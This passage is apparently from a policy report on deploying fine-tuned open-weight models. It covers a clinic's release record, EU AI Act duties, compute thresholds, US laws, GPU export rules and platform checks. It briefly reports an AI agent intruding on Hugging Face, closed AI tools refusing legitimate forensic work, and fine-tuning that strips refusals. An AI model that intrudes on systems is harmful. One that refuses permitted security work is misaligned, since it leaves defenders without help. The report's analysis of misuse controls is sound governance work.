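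They also describe the benefits of wider access. Small laboratories can study how models fail, volunteers can adapt models to languages that a large company would ignore, and civic groups can build their own fact-checkers. Security teams benefit too. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by an AI agent, some closed tools refused for safety reasons to help with the forensic work. According to 字母榜, its staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and contained the intrusion. The example comes from an alliance of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, that oppose early limits on open-weight models, so it is probably one of their strongest.

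Making deployment slow again would take these gains away from everyone, whereas the pause a deployer needs can be short. An hour may be enough for a tool that drafts internal emails. A service that answers patients' questions needs weeks, and for most of that time it should have few users and someone reading its answers.

### A one-page release record

A deployer can use the pause before launch to fill in a one-page record, which takes about an hour if the tests already exist. Colleagues can then object to specific points, and a later reviewer can compare the running service with the approved one. The record should name the person who can block the release, who shouldn't be the person who trained the model. It should also give the date the approval expires and list the changes that require a new record, which would have included Tessa's upgrade.

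The clinic and all the test results in this example are invented. The clinic has no earlier model, so rolling back means returning to the booking form it used before.

| Entry | Harbour Street Clinic, appointment assistant, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Books, moves and cancels appointments in the website's chat window, about 60 chats a day |
| Must never | Give medical advice, judge how urgent a symptom is, or reveal another patient's appointments |
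| Model | Qwen3-8B with the clinic's adapter merged in; hashes of all files are in the release folder |
| Training data | 2,400 example chats that staff wrote; no real patient messages |
| Host and cost | Bedrock Custom Model Import, Frankfurt; up to $86 per ten-hour day, with an alert at $100 |
| Booking test, 1,000 tasks | 94.1% correct on the tested copy, 93.6% on the endpoint, 87.6% for the base model with a good prompt |
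| Harmful requests, 440 | The base model complied with 21, this model with 24: no clear difference |
| Symptoms, medicines and self-harm, 300 | No harmful answers; the true rate could still be 1% |
| Harmless requests that sound risky, 250 | The base model refused 5, this model 7 |
| Filter | Bedrock Guardrails on prompts and answers; on 13 November it blocked a test request sent through the website |
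| Keys and logs | The key stays on the server and works only for this model; the clinic deletes logs after 30 days |
| Objection | In an early test, a receptionist saw the assistant offer a slot the following week to a patient with chest pain. The website now shows the emergency number and stops the chat when a message mentions a listed symptom. The team repeated all tests on 12 November |
| Trained by | An outside contractor, who has no permission to deploy |
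| Approved by | The practice manager and one doctor, 16 November 2026 |
| Rollout | Half of all chats for two weeks from 23 November; reception reads every one, about 30 a day |
| Stop if | The assistant does anything on the "must never" line, or makes more than two wrong bookings in a day |
| Rollback | Anyone at reception can switch off the chat window, which brings back the old booking form; took two minutes on 13 November |
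| New record needed for | Any change to the weights, prompt, filter, engine or host, including changes by the contractor or AWS |
| Approval ends | 26 February 2027, when the chat window switches off unless the practice manager has renewed it |

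## Legal duties of developers, fine-tuners and hosting platforms

A release record is voluntary, but the law imposes other duties, which depend on what each organisation did with the model, whose name the product carries and where its users are. Fernbrook, an invented example, is a Dublin company with eight employees and revenue of €2 million a year. It downloaded Qwen3-8B from Hugging Face, fine-tuned it on 10,000 example questions about leave, payslips and expenses, and runs the resulting assistant on a rented endpoint. Since May 2026, Fernbrook has sold the assistant under its own name to employers in the EU and the United States.

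### Models, systems and providers

In the EU, most of Fernbrook's AI-specific duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. An AI system infers from its input what answers, recommendations or decisions to produce. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Alibaba's weights are therefore a model, and Fernbrook's assistant, with its login page and chat window, is a system.

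The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than private purposes. Under the EU AI Act, Fernbrook is therefore a provider and its customers are the deployers, although engineers would call Fernbrook the deployer because it runs the endpoint.

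| Party | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Provider of the model |
| Hugging Face, which distributes the weights | No role that the Act names |
| The hosting platform | No role that the Act names |
| Fernbrook | Provider of the assistant |
| An employer that subscribes | Deployer of the assistant |

An organisation that builds a system for its own use has both roles. The clinic in the release record would be the provider of its appointment assistant even though an outside contractor trained the model, because the clinic had the system developed and put it into service under its own name.

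As the provider of an ordinary chat assistant, Fernbrook has fairly few legal duties. It has to make sure employees know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and mark the assistant's text as artificial in a form that software can detect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the Act, gave providers of systems on sale before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. Starting an endpoint on Foundry or Modal does not include this step, so Fernbrook has to build it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Small companies face the lower of the two, which for Fernbrook is €60,000.

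### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Fernbrook changed Alibaba's model, so it may now also be the provider of a new one. The AI Act does not settle this, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission answered the question in guidelines it issued two weeks before the rules for models took effect.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most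 powerful models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A common rule of thumb makes the comparison easy:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so training an 8-billion-weight model took roughly 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning took three passes through Fernbrook's 10,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each, which makes 30 million tokens and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table converts these figures into hours on an H100, assuming that it runs at about 40 per cent of its peak speed and costs $3.99 an hour.

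| | FLOP | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernbrook's fine-tuning | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | $4 |
| A third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | $92,000 |
| A third of Qwen3-8B's training | 5.8 × 10²³ | 400,000 | $1.6 million |
| A third of 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $9.2 million |

Fernbrook would have to repeat its training 400,000 times to become the provider of a new model. But a larger company could reach the second row, so it matters whether the base developer has published enough to estimate how much training the original model received. If Alibaba had not published the number of training tokens, the limit for its customers would be about 17 times lower.

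A fine-tuner that becomes a model provider has fewer duties than Alibaba has for the original model, because its duties cover only the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can still fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rule that small companies face the lower figure doesn't apply to these fines. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but Fernbrook's theoretical maximum would rise from €60,000 to €15 million.

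The Commission's FAQ presents the threshold as the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider, which it says happens only in exceptional cases. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), published by the law firm DLA Piper on Technology's Legal Edge, instead describes the threshold as a presumption. On that reading, a fine-tuner becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which regulators judge case by case. Someone who removed the refusals from a very powerful model might then become its provider after an hour of training. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

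Computing power is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that a short training run on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. Such a run uses a tiny fraction of the computing power in any of these limits. The threshold protects small companies from paperwork designed for companies like Alibaba, which seems right, but it also means that most fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards creates no new duties relating to the model.

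Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the systems lack adequate safeguards against it. The preamble to the amendment that introduced the ban lists refusal training, prompt checks and content filters as possible safeguards. A company could break this rule by accident if its fine-tuning weakened an image model's refusals. The rule is of little concern to Fernbrook because its assistant writes only text about payslips.

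### When a customer changes the purpose

If a German employer used Fernbrook's assistant to rank job applicants, it would be using it for recruitment, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Providers of systems for such uses must manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and, before launch, assess whether the system complies.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the employer becomes the provider of the high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose. Fernbrook is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the employer enough technical documentation to judge compliance, describe the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and provide targeted access for testing. The July amendment spelled out these three duties and introduced fines for neglecting them.

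Fernbrook can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Most suppliers will probably include such a statement because it is easy to add. An employer who ignores it then has all the duties of a provider and no right to Fernbrook's documents. This is fair to Fernbrook but does little for job applicants, because the employer probably knows least about how the model works.

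The sentence works only if Fernbrook's marketing is consistent with it. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on sales materials and promotional statements. A web page that recommends the assistant for sorting CVs would make Fernbrook itself the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of its terms of service.

Under the same article, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system also becomes its provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. So does a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that such changes can require suppliers with no high-risk products of their own to help with their customers'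 compliance. It calls on the EU to clarify how far that obligation goes.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

A system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years if its maker leaves the design alone. It is unclear whether a new round of fine-tuning counts as a significant change. If it does, the maker has a reason not to retrain a model that has started to give poor answers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

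### The open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models normally have four duties. They must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from its first two duties, which are to keep technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. The exemption applies only if the licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. It does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is in this class.

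Qwen3-8B has an open-source licence, and its training compute of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below that threshold. Alibaba must still provide a copyright policy and a data summary, but it doesn't have to give Fernbrook any documentation beyond what it published with the weights. The exemption doesn't reduce Fernbrook's own duties, which come from selling a system.

This becomes awkward if Fernbrook sells a recruitment tool. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must set out what information and help the provider will receive. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. Read literally, the article would require Fernbrook to have a written agreement with Alibaba, which may not know that Fernbrook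 exists. A company planning a high-risk product may find it easier to choose a base developer that will sign such an agreement.

If a base developer explicitly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider of the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview. It would then have to answer for training data that it never saw. A licence check before fine-tuning should therefore look for territorial limits as well as limits on commercial use.

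### Platforms and model hubs

The Act defines providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not hosts. The closest match is the distributor, a company in the supply chain that makes an AI system available on the EU market. Neither Hugging Face nor a hosting platform fits that definition well, because Hugging Face mostly passes on models rather than finished systems, and a hosting platform runs a model that its customer chose. They aren't providers either, as long as the model carries someone else's name. A platform that sells a chat assistant under its own brand is the provider of that assistant.

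Two provisions could still affect a host once the high-risk rules apply. The first requires companies that supply services for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement. It seems to apply to a platform that knowingly hosts a recruitment tool, and breaking it can lead to a fine.

The second is the rule on substantial modification, which covers changes by any third party. Platforms often upgrade the engines of hosted systems, and some convert weights to a lower-precision number format, which can weaken a model's refusals. If such a change affected a recruitment tool's compliance, the rule's wording could make the platform the provider of a high-risk system. Regulators probably didn't intend this, and no court has ruled on it. Fernbrook can reduce the risk by including expected engine updates in its assessment, because changes planned for in the assessment are not substantial modifications.

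Other EU laws do have categories for hosts. Data protection law treats a platform that handles personal data for a customer as a processor and requires the two to have a contract. The Digital Services Act probably covers model hubs as hosting services, which must act on reports of illegal content. Neither law requires a host to test a model or ask what it is for.

### Who enforces the EU rules, and from when

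The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines. Its AI Office also supervises systems whose maker trained the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems, so an Irish authority is responsible for Fernbrook and a German one for the employer in Germany. If Fernbrook did enough training to become the provider of its own model, the AI Office would normally take over supervision of the assistant as well.

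| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those providers; disclosure and marking rules for chat assistants |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking rule for systems already on sale before August; ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
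| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so it has until August 2027 to publish the data summary for the model that Fernbrook uses. Until Alibaba does, Fernbrook has to rely on the model card.

Laws other than the AI Act determine who must compensate someone harmed by the assistant. A revised EU directive on product liability, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation from its manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. The directive has no compute threshold, so a small fine-tuner could be liable for damage even if it has no duties as a model provider under the AI Act.

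### State laws in the United States

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. These laws place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
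| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Fernbrook used about one 70-millionth of that, and reaching the threshold would take roughly $277 million of H100 time at the price above. The law counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it used that much computing itself. Someone who downloads a frontier model and trains it for a few hours is therefore outside the law, even if the result is more dangerous than the original. Qwen3-8B is also far below the threshold, so Fernbrook can't expect a safety framework for it.

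The three laws regulate companies as developers, not hosts. Microsoft may have duties because it trains large models, but hosting a fine-tuned Qwen model on Foundry adds no others. Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but none is law (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Ordinary law still applies to Fernbrook's American sales, including federal consumer law, which forbids deceptive claims, such as false claims about what an AI product can do. Rules for particular uses can also matter more than rules for models. If a customer in New York City used the assistant to rank job applicants, a city law in force since 2023 would require an independent bias audit first. As in the EU, this duty depends on how the customer uses the system.

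### The rule on remote access to chips

Export controls affect cloud companies more directly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described its new rule as a way to stop customers from using remote computing to get around the restrictions on chip shipments.

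The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

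"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that share work and data as a single network. A cloud company therefore can't stay below it by spreading its Chinese customers across linked sites, though it may be able to serve them from an unlinked site.

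Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

The rule depends on where the customer's company is based, not where the model comes from, so Fernbrook can run a Chinese model on American chips in Europe without a licence under this rule. A Chinese subsidiary in Dublin with one rented GPU is far below the limit by itself, but its platform has to add up the computing it provides to all such customers. Platforms will therefore probably ask more customers who owns them. Fernbrook will probably be asked when it opens an account, and may face a delay if its ownership is complicated.

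The rule also formally removed an export classification for AI model weights that the previous administration had created in January 2025. It added licence requirements for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. This could make GPUs scarcer for anyone who has to keep data in those countries.

### What the contracts add

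Where the law doesn't specify a host's duties, responsibility depends on the contract, which the platform usually writes. The AWS Customer Agreement makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them, unless AWS caused the problem by breaching the agreement. If a thief uses Fernbrook's key, Fernbrook therefore owes the bill by default.

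Fernbrook gets even less protection from the base developer. Qwen3-8B is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software without any warranty. If the model gives dangerous advice, Fernbrook has no contract under which Alibaba would share the cost.

An eight-person company can't renegotiate AWS's standard terms. It can compare platforms before choosing one, and it writes the contracts with its own customers. These are the points worth checking:

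| Agreement | What to look for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With the platform | Notice before changes to the engine, number format or model version | Each change needs a new test |
| With the platform | Prompt notice of security incidents, and access to logs | Fernbrook may have to explain an incident to its customers |
| With the platform | A cap on spending or on liability for stolen keys | The standard terms put this cost on the customer |
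| With customers | No use for hiring, promotion or dismissal | Keeps Fernbrook out of the duty to support a high-risk system |
| With customers | A duty to report harmful answers | Only customers see how employees use the assistant |

A contract can divide costs, but it usually can't change who counts as a provider under the AI Act. If a platform's undisclosed update led the assistant to give employees wrong advice about sick leave, Fernbrook might recover money from the platform, but the Irish authority would still hold Fernbrook responsible as the provider. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but these will help Fernbrook only if a platform agrees to them.

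## Should platforms check who deploys what?

The law requires little of hosting platforms, so each one decides how closely to examine its customers and their models. A platform can act when someone opens an account, when they choose or upload a model, before a fine-tuned model goes live, while people are using the endpoint, and after something has gone wrong. Stricter checks would stop some misuse, but they would also burden honest customers and push some dishonest ones to hosts that don't check.

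### Checking customers

A platform can bill an account without always knowing who is behind it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. All four tie requests to an account and keep logs, which is less than the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Anthropic can ask for identity documents and biometric data, but only in certain circumstances. OpenAI raises usage limits based on a customer's total payments, at thresholds between $5 and $1,000, rather than on identity.

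A stricter check at sign-up would still miss anyone using a stolen key, because the key belongs to a real customer who would have passed the check.

On Hugging Face, a model's owner can require visitors to accept a licence and share contact details before downloading it. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, note that hubs don't verify these details, so the step may be little more than "friction theatre". For Meta's Llama 2, Hugging Face went further and admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. Such a list works only while nobody on it shares the files. Meta had restricted the first LLaMA model to researchers, but copies soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

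### What model hubs accept

Foundry and Vertex AI both offer models from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one, so Hugging Face's rules affect what the cloud platforms run. Gorwa and Veale studied how those rules developed. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for hate speech. Kilcher used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post over 30,000 messages on the board, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

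Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. After three days, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the project but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the test window and one-click deployment. Staff then looked for a way to restrict the model to researchers, found none, and blocked access completely.

A year later Hugging Face adopted a content policy that covered models. Its list of restricted content in August 2023 included malware, harassment, and material that promotes weapons development or self-harm. The list didn't include models altered to stop refusing requests, and such models were still on the site during Han and Takahashi's 2026 audit. The deployment steps on Foundry and Modal don't check for removed refusals either, although a platform's terms may forbid what the deployer does with the model.

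The rules Hugging Face did have could restrict more than users expected. In August 2023 it removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the licence of a software component behind the model. Hugging Face later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether a government was behind the request. When GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, received a similar demand from China in 2021, it apparently refused to remove the files worldwide.

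Enforcement is uneven as well. GitHub deleted DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women, but copies were online again in 2023. Civitai, an image-model hub that reportedly had fewer than ten employees, promised human review of new images from models of real people or minors, but only if the uploader had labelled the model that way. The people most likely to cause harm could avoid review by leaving the label off.

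### Testing models before they run

Microsoft and OpenAI test models that customers fine-tune on their services, but those tests don't cover weights that a customer trained elsewhere. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a voluntary checklist from a coalition of companies, charities and universities, describes a review that hosts could add before upload. The host would check whether the documentation covers the training data, known limitations and safety tests. The coalition also warns that reviews would slow developers down, because they update models often, and that a host that approves every model starts to look like a publisher.

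Most public models would probably fail a review that required model cards to name the training data, since few of the cards in Han and Takahashi's audit did. But developers could pass within minutes by asking a language model to write a convincing card, so a review of documents alone would mostly favor those who complete the paperwork.

A platform could instead test the model's behaviour, and the computing would cost very little. Answering 440 harmful requests with 500 tokens each produces 220,000 tokens, which takes an H100 about 25 seconds at the speed Verma measured for a 14-billion-weight model. Starting the model takes about another 75 seconds. At DigitalOcean's price, this costs 12 cents, and having a model judge the answers costs about as much again. Hugging Face hosted more than 300,000 models in August 2023, and testing that many would cost about $36,000 before judging.

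Deciding what to do with the result is harder. A model that lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning might score the same as one whose maker removed them on purpose, so platforms can't use the test to distinguish careless deployers from malicious ones. Security researchers and people who train content filters may also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse.

The platform could still run a model that fails, but put a content filter that it controls in front of the endpoint. The filter would be a minor inconvenience for a payroll assistant. A researcher who needed unfiltered answers could apply for an exemption, much as customers must ask Microsoft before turning off filters for the models it sells.

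### Monitoring and suspension

Partnership on AI recommends that hosts monitor use directly when they run the model themselves. If people download the model, the host can only respond to reports of abuse and make the model harder to find. Platforms that run models have the access they need to monitor use, but few use it for open-weight models, as the section on filters showed.

Even a platform that reads the traffic can struggle to judge it, because a security tester and a criminal may ask the same model to write the same exploit. GitHub had a similar problem in 2021, when it removed sample code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email software. Researchers protested because publishing such code after a fix is released is normal practice, and many suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub then narrowed its policy to cases in which attackers use its own servers to deliver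 malware. A platform that hosts language models could similarly base its rules on what an endpoint is doing, such as sending thousands of fraudulent messages, rather than on what the model could do.

When platforms find misuse, they usually respond in steps. Anthropic's policy allows it to slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Partnership on AI also lists warnings, lower search rankings and reports to the authorities. Hubs can take these steps more easily against people who upload models, because uploaders need accounts, than against people who download them. When a host suspends a deployer, the endpoint stops at once, but a deployer who kept the weights can start again elsewhere.

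### The case for gatekeepers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers, which supply GPUs to AI developers, should have legal duties to help enforce AI rules. Governments see little of what AI companies do and often rely on the companies' own reports, while cloud providers already hold billing and usage data. Private companies in other industries have a similar role. Airlines verify passengers' identities and can refuse boarding, and banks keep records and try to stop illegal transfers.

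They propose four roles, shown here with an assessment of how each would apply to a small fine-tuned model, which they do not discuss.

| Role | What Heim and colleagues have in mind | For a fine-tuned model on one rented GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect weights and data from theft | Works the same way |
| Record-keeper | Record who uses how much computing | Easy, because the bill already shows it |
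| Verifier | Confirm identities and detect very large training runs | Identity checks work, but the amount of computing reveals nothing about harm |
| Enforcer | Refuse customers or models that lack a licence | Possible, but no licence exists to check |

The paper focuses on frontier models and leaves out services that offer a ready-made model. Its US case study was Executive Order 14110, which told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The US government has since revoked the order.

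Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Position* that testing a model before release misses abilities that users add later through tools, extra computing or private data. They recommend rules for cloud companies as well as developers. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A cloud company can see what customers do with a model after release, although it sees less of the tools they run on their own machines.

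For now, official guidance in this area is voluntary. The US standards agency NIST has a general framework for managing AI risks, and in January 2025 it published a second draft of guidance on misuse that also covers other companies in the supply chain. Ansari rates self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern the use of AI models, because voluntary rules don't apply to companies that choose not to join.

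### What the checks would cost

The privacy problem gets worse as models get smaller. Heim and colleagues describe how a platform can detect a huge training run from billing records and hardware measurements, without access to the customer's data. But a fraudster's 8-billion-weight model uses a GPU in much the same way as a clinic's booking assistant, so the platform would have to read the prompts to tell them apart. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications and considers the legal basis for such monitoring unsettled.

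Small organisations would also find the checks harder. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their rules target customers who spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't hold if the same rules apply to someone renting one GPU. A company like Fernbrook could send its registration papers and wait a few days, but a volunteer group adapting a model to a minority language may have no papers to send. Small hosts would struggle too. Civitai, for example, would have had to review tens of thousands of models with a handful of staff.

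People can also take their models elsewhere. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user said they spent an hour downloading every celebrity model they had liked in case they were removed. Others launched Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer hub designed to resist moderation. GPU rental is no easier to control. Sarı's price index tracks 75 providers, so strict checks at the five largest would leave 70 alternatives.

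How much this weakens the checks depends on the model. A check is easy to avoid if the model runs on a laptop, and much harder if it is as large as Kimi K3, which most people can use only through a host. Goemans and colleagues describe a trend of small models matching larger ones by using much more computing for each answer, as a Qwen model with 4 billion weights did with OpenAI's o3-mini. Such techniques make small open-weight models more useful to attackers but also more expensive to run, which could send some attackers back to rented GPUs.

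### Ansari's twenty controls

Ansari's study is the most systematic attempt to compare controls on deployed models. Ansari began with 27 candidate controls, kept the 20 that had support from both academic work and company documentation, and assigned each of them one of four ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already sells or runs the technical basis for it | 15 |
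| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | No working version | 1 |

The 15 controls include account identity, access control, output filtering, rate limits and suspension. The top rating means only that the building blocks for a control can be bought, so a control with that rating can still be easy to defeat. Another of the 15 is reporting the results of safety and ability tests. OpenAI's Evals platform counted as evidence for that control, but it was due to shut down on 30 November.

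Ansari then judged each control against opponents with low, medium and high resources in four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, its users, and people who fine-tune it. Account identity, access control, filtering and suspension are adequate against an organisation with few resources that runs a model. None of the 20 controls is adequate against a state that runs one, though three are partly effective: rate limits, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool calls, and secure hardware that can prove which model is running.

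The result for states is almost true by definition, because Ansari assumes that a state runs models on its own servers, where a platform's rules don't apply. The result is therefore weak evidence against checks on ordinary customers. States also don't always host their own models, as the group that used Claude Code shows. Ansari rates three of the 20 controls as adequate for states that use someone else's service.

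Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, because they are part of the weights. It can't remove a separate content filter, a rate limit or the platform's power to close the account, unless the person fine-tuning also controls the server. A platform can therefore keep some control over a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but only if it has put a filter in place.

Ansari's scores for filtering and suspension against skilled fine-tuners don't count these outside protections, so a platform that has them would do better than its scores. The score for test reports may be too high, because Ansari rates the reports adequate against fine-tuners at every skill level but acknowledges that a skilled attacker could skip the test or submit a different model.

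Ansari assigned these ratings alone, based on documents, and did not test any of the systems by attacking them. The companies' documentation dates from May 2026, and Ansari searched it for keywords instead of reading it all. For AWS, Ansari used a single guide of about 4,800 pages. The study excludes Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and mentions open-weight models run on private machines only as a gap.

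An engineer who had not worked on the study independently rated seven of the 20 controls for readiness. The two raters agreed on five, and the engineer was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed 71 per cent of the time, and would have agreed about 39 per cent of the time by chance because both gave the top rating often. That gives a moderate kappa of 0.53. Ansari's headline figure of 0.74 comes from a version of kappa that gives less weight to small disagreements. With only seven items, one changed rating would move that figure by about 0.13. Nobody repeated the 240 judgements about opponents, which include the findings on states and fine-tuning.

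### Evidence that would change the answer

The argument for checks would be stronger if platforms showed that most people they suspend don't return under another name or move to another host. Platforms could partly estimate how many do by sharing hashes of the weights they have removed, though retraining a model for a few minutes would change its hash. It would also help to know how many harmful fine-tuned models run on rented GPUs, because checking platform customers would achieve little if most run on private machines.

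The argument against checks would be stronger if many honest customers failed them or gave up. Platforms could publish how many customers they turn away and how many succeed on appeal, broken down by company size and country. A low failure rate among small foreign customers would weaken the claim that checks shut them out.

A large platform could test identity checks by requiring them for a random half of its new customers, then comparing abandoned sign-ups and later abuse in the two groups. Suppose one in 1,000 unchecked accounts is abusive and the check halves that rate. The platform would need about 47,000 new accounts in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Comparing abandoned sign-ups would take far fewer accounts, so the platform would know how much the check deters honest customers long before it could measure any reduction in abuse.
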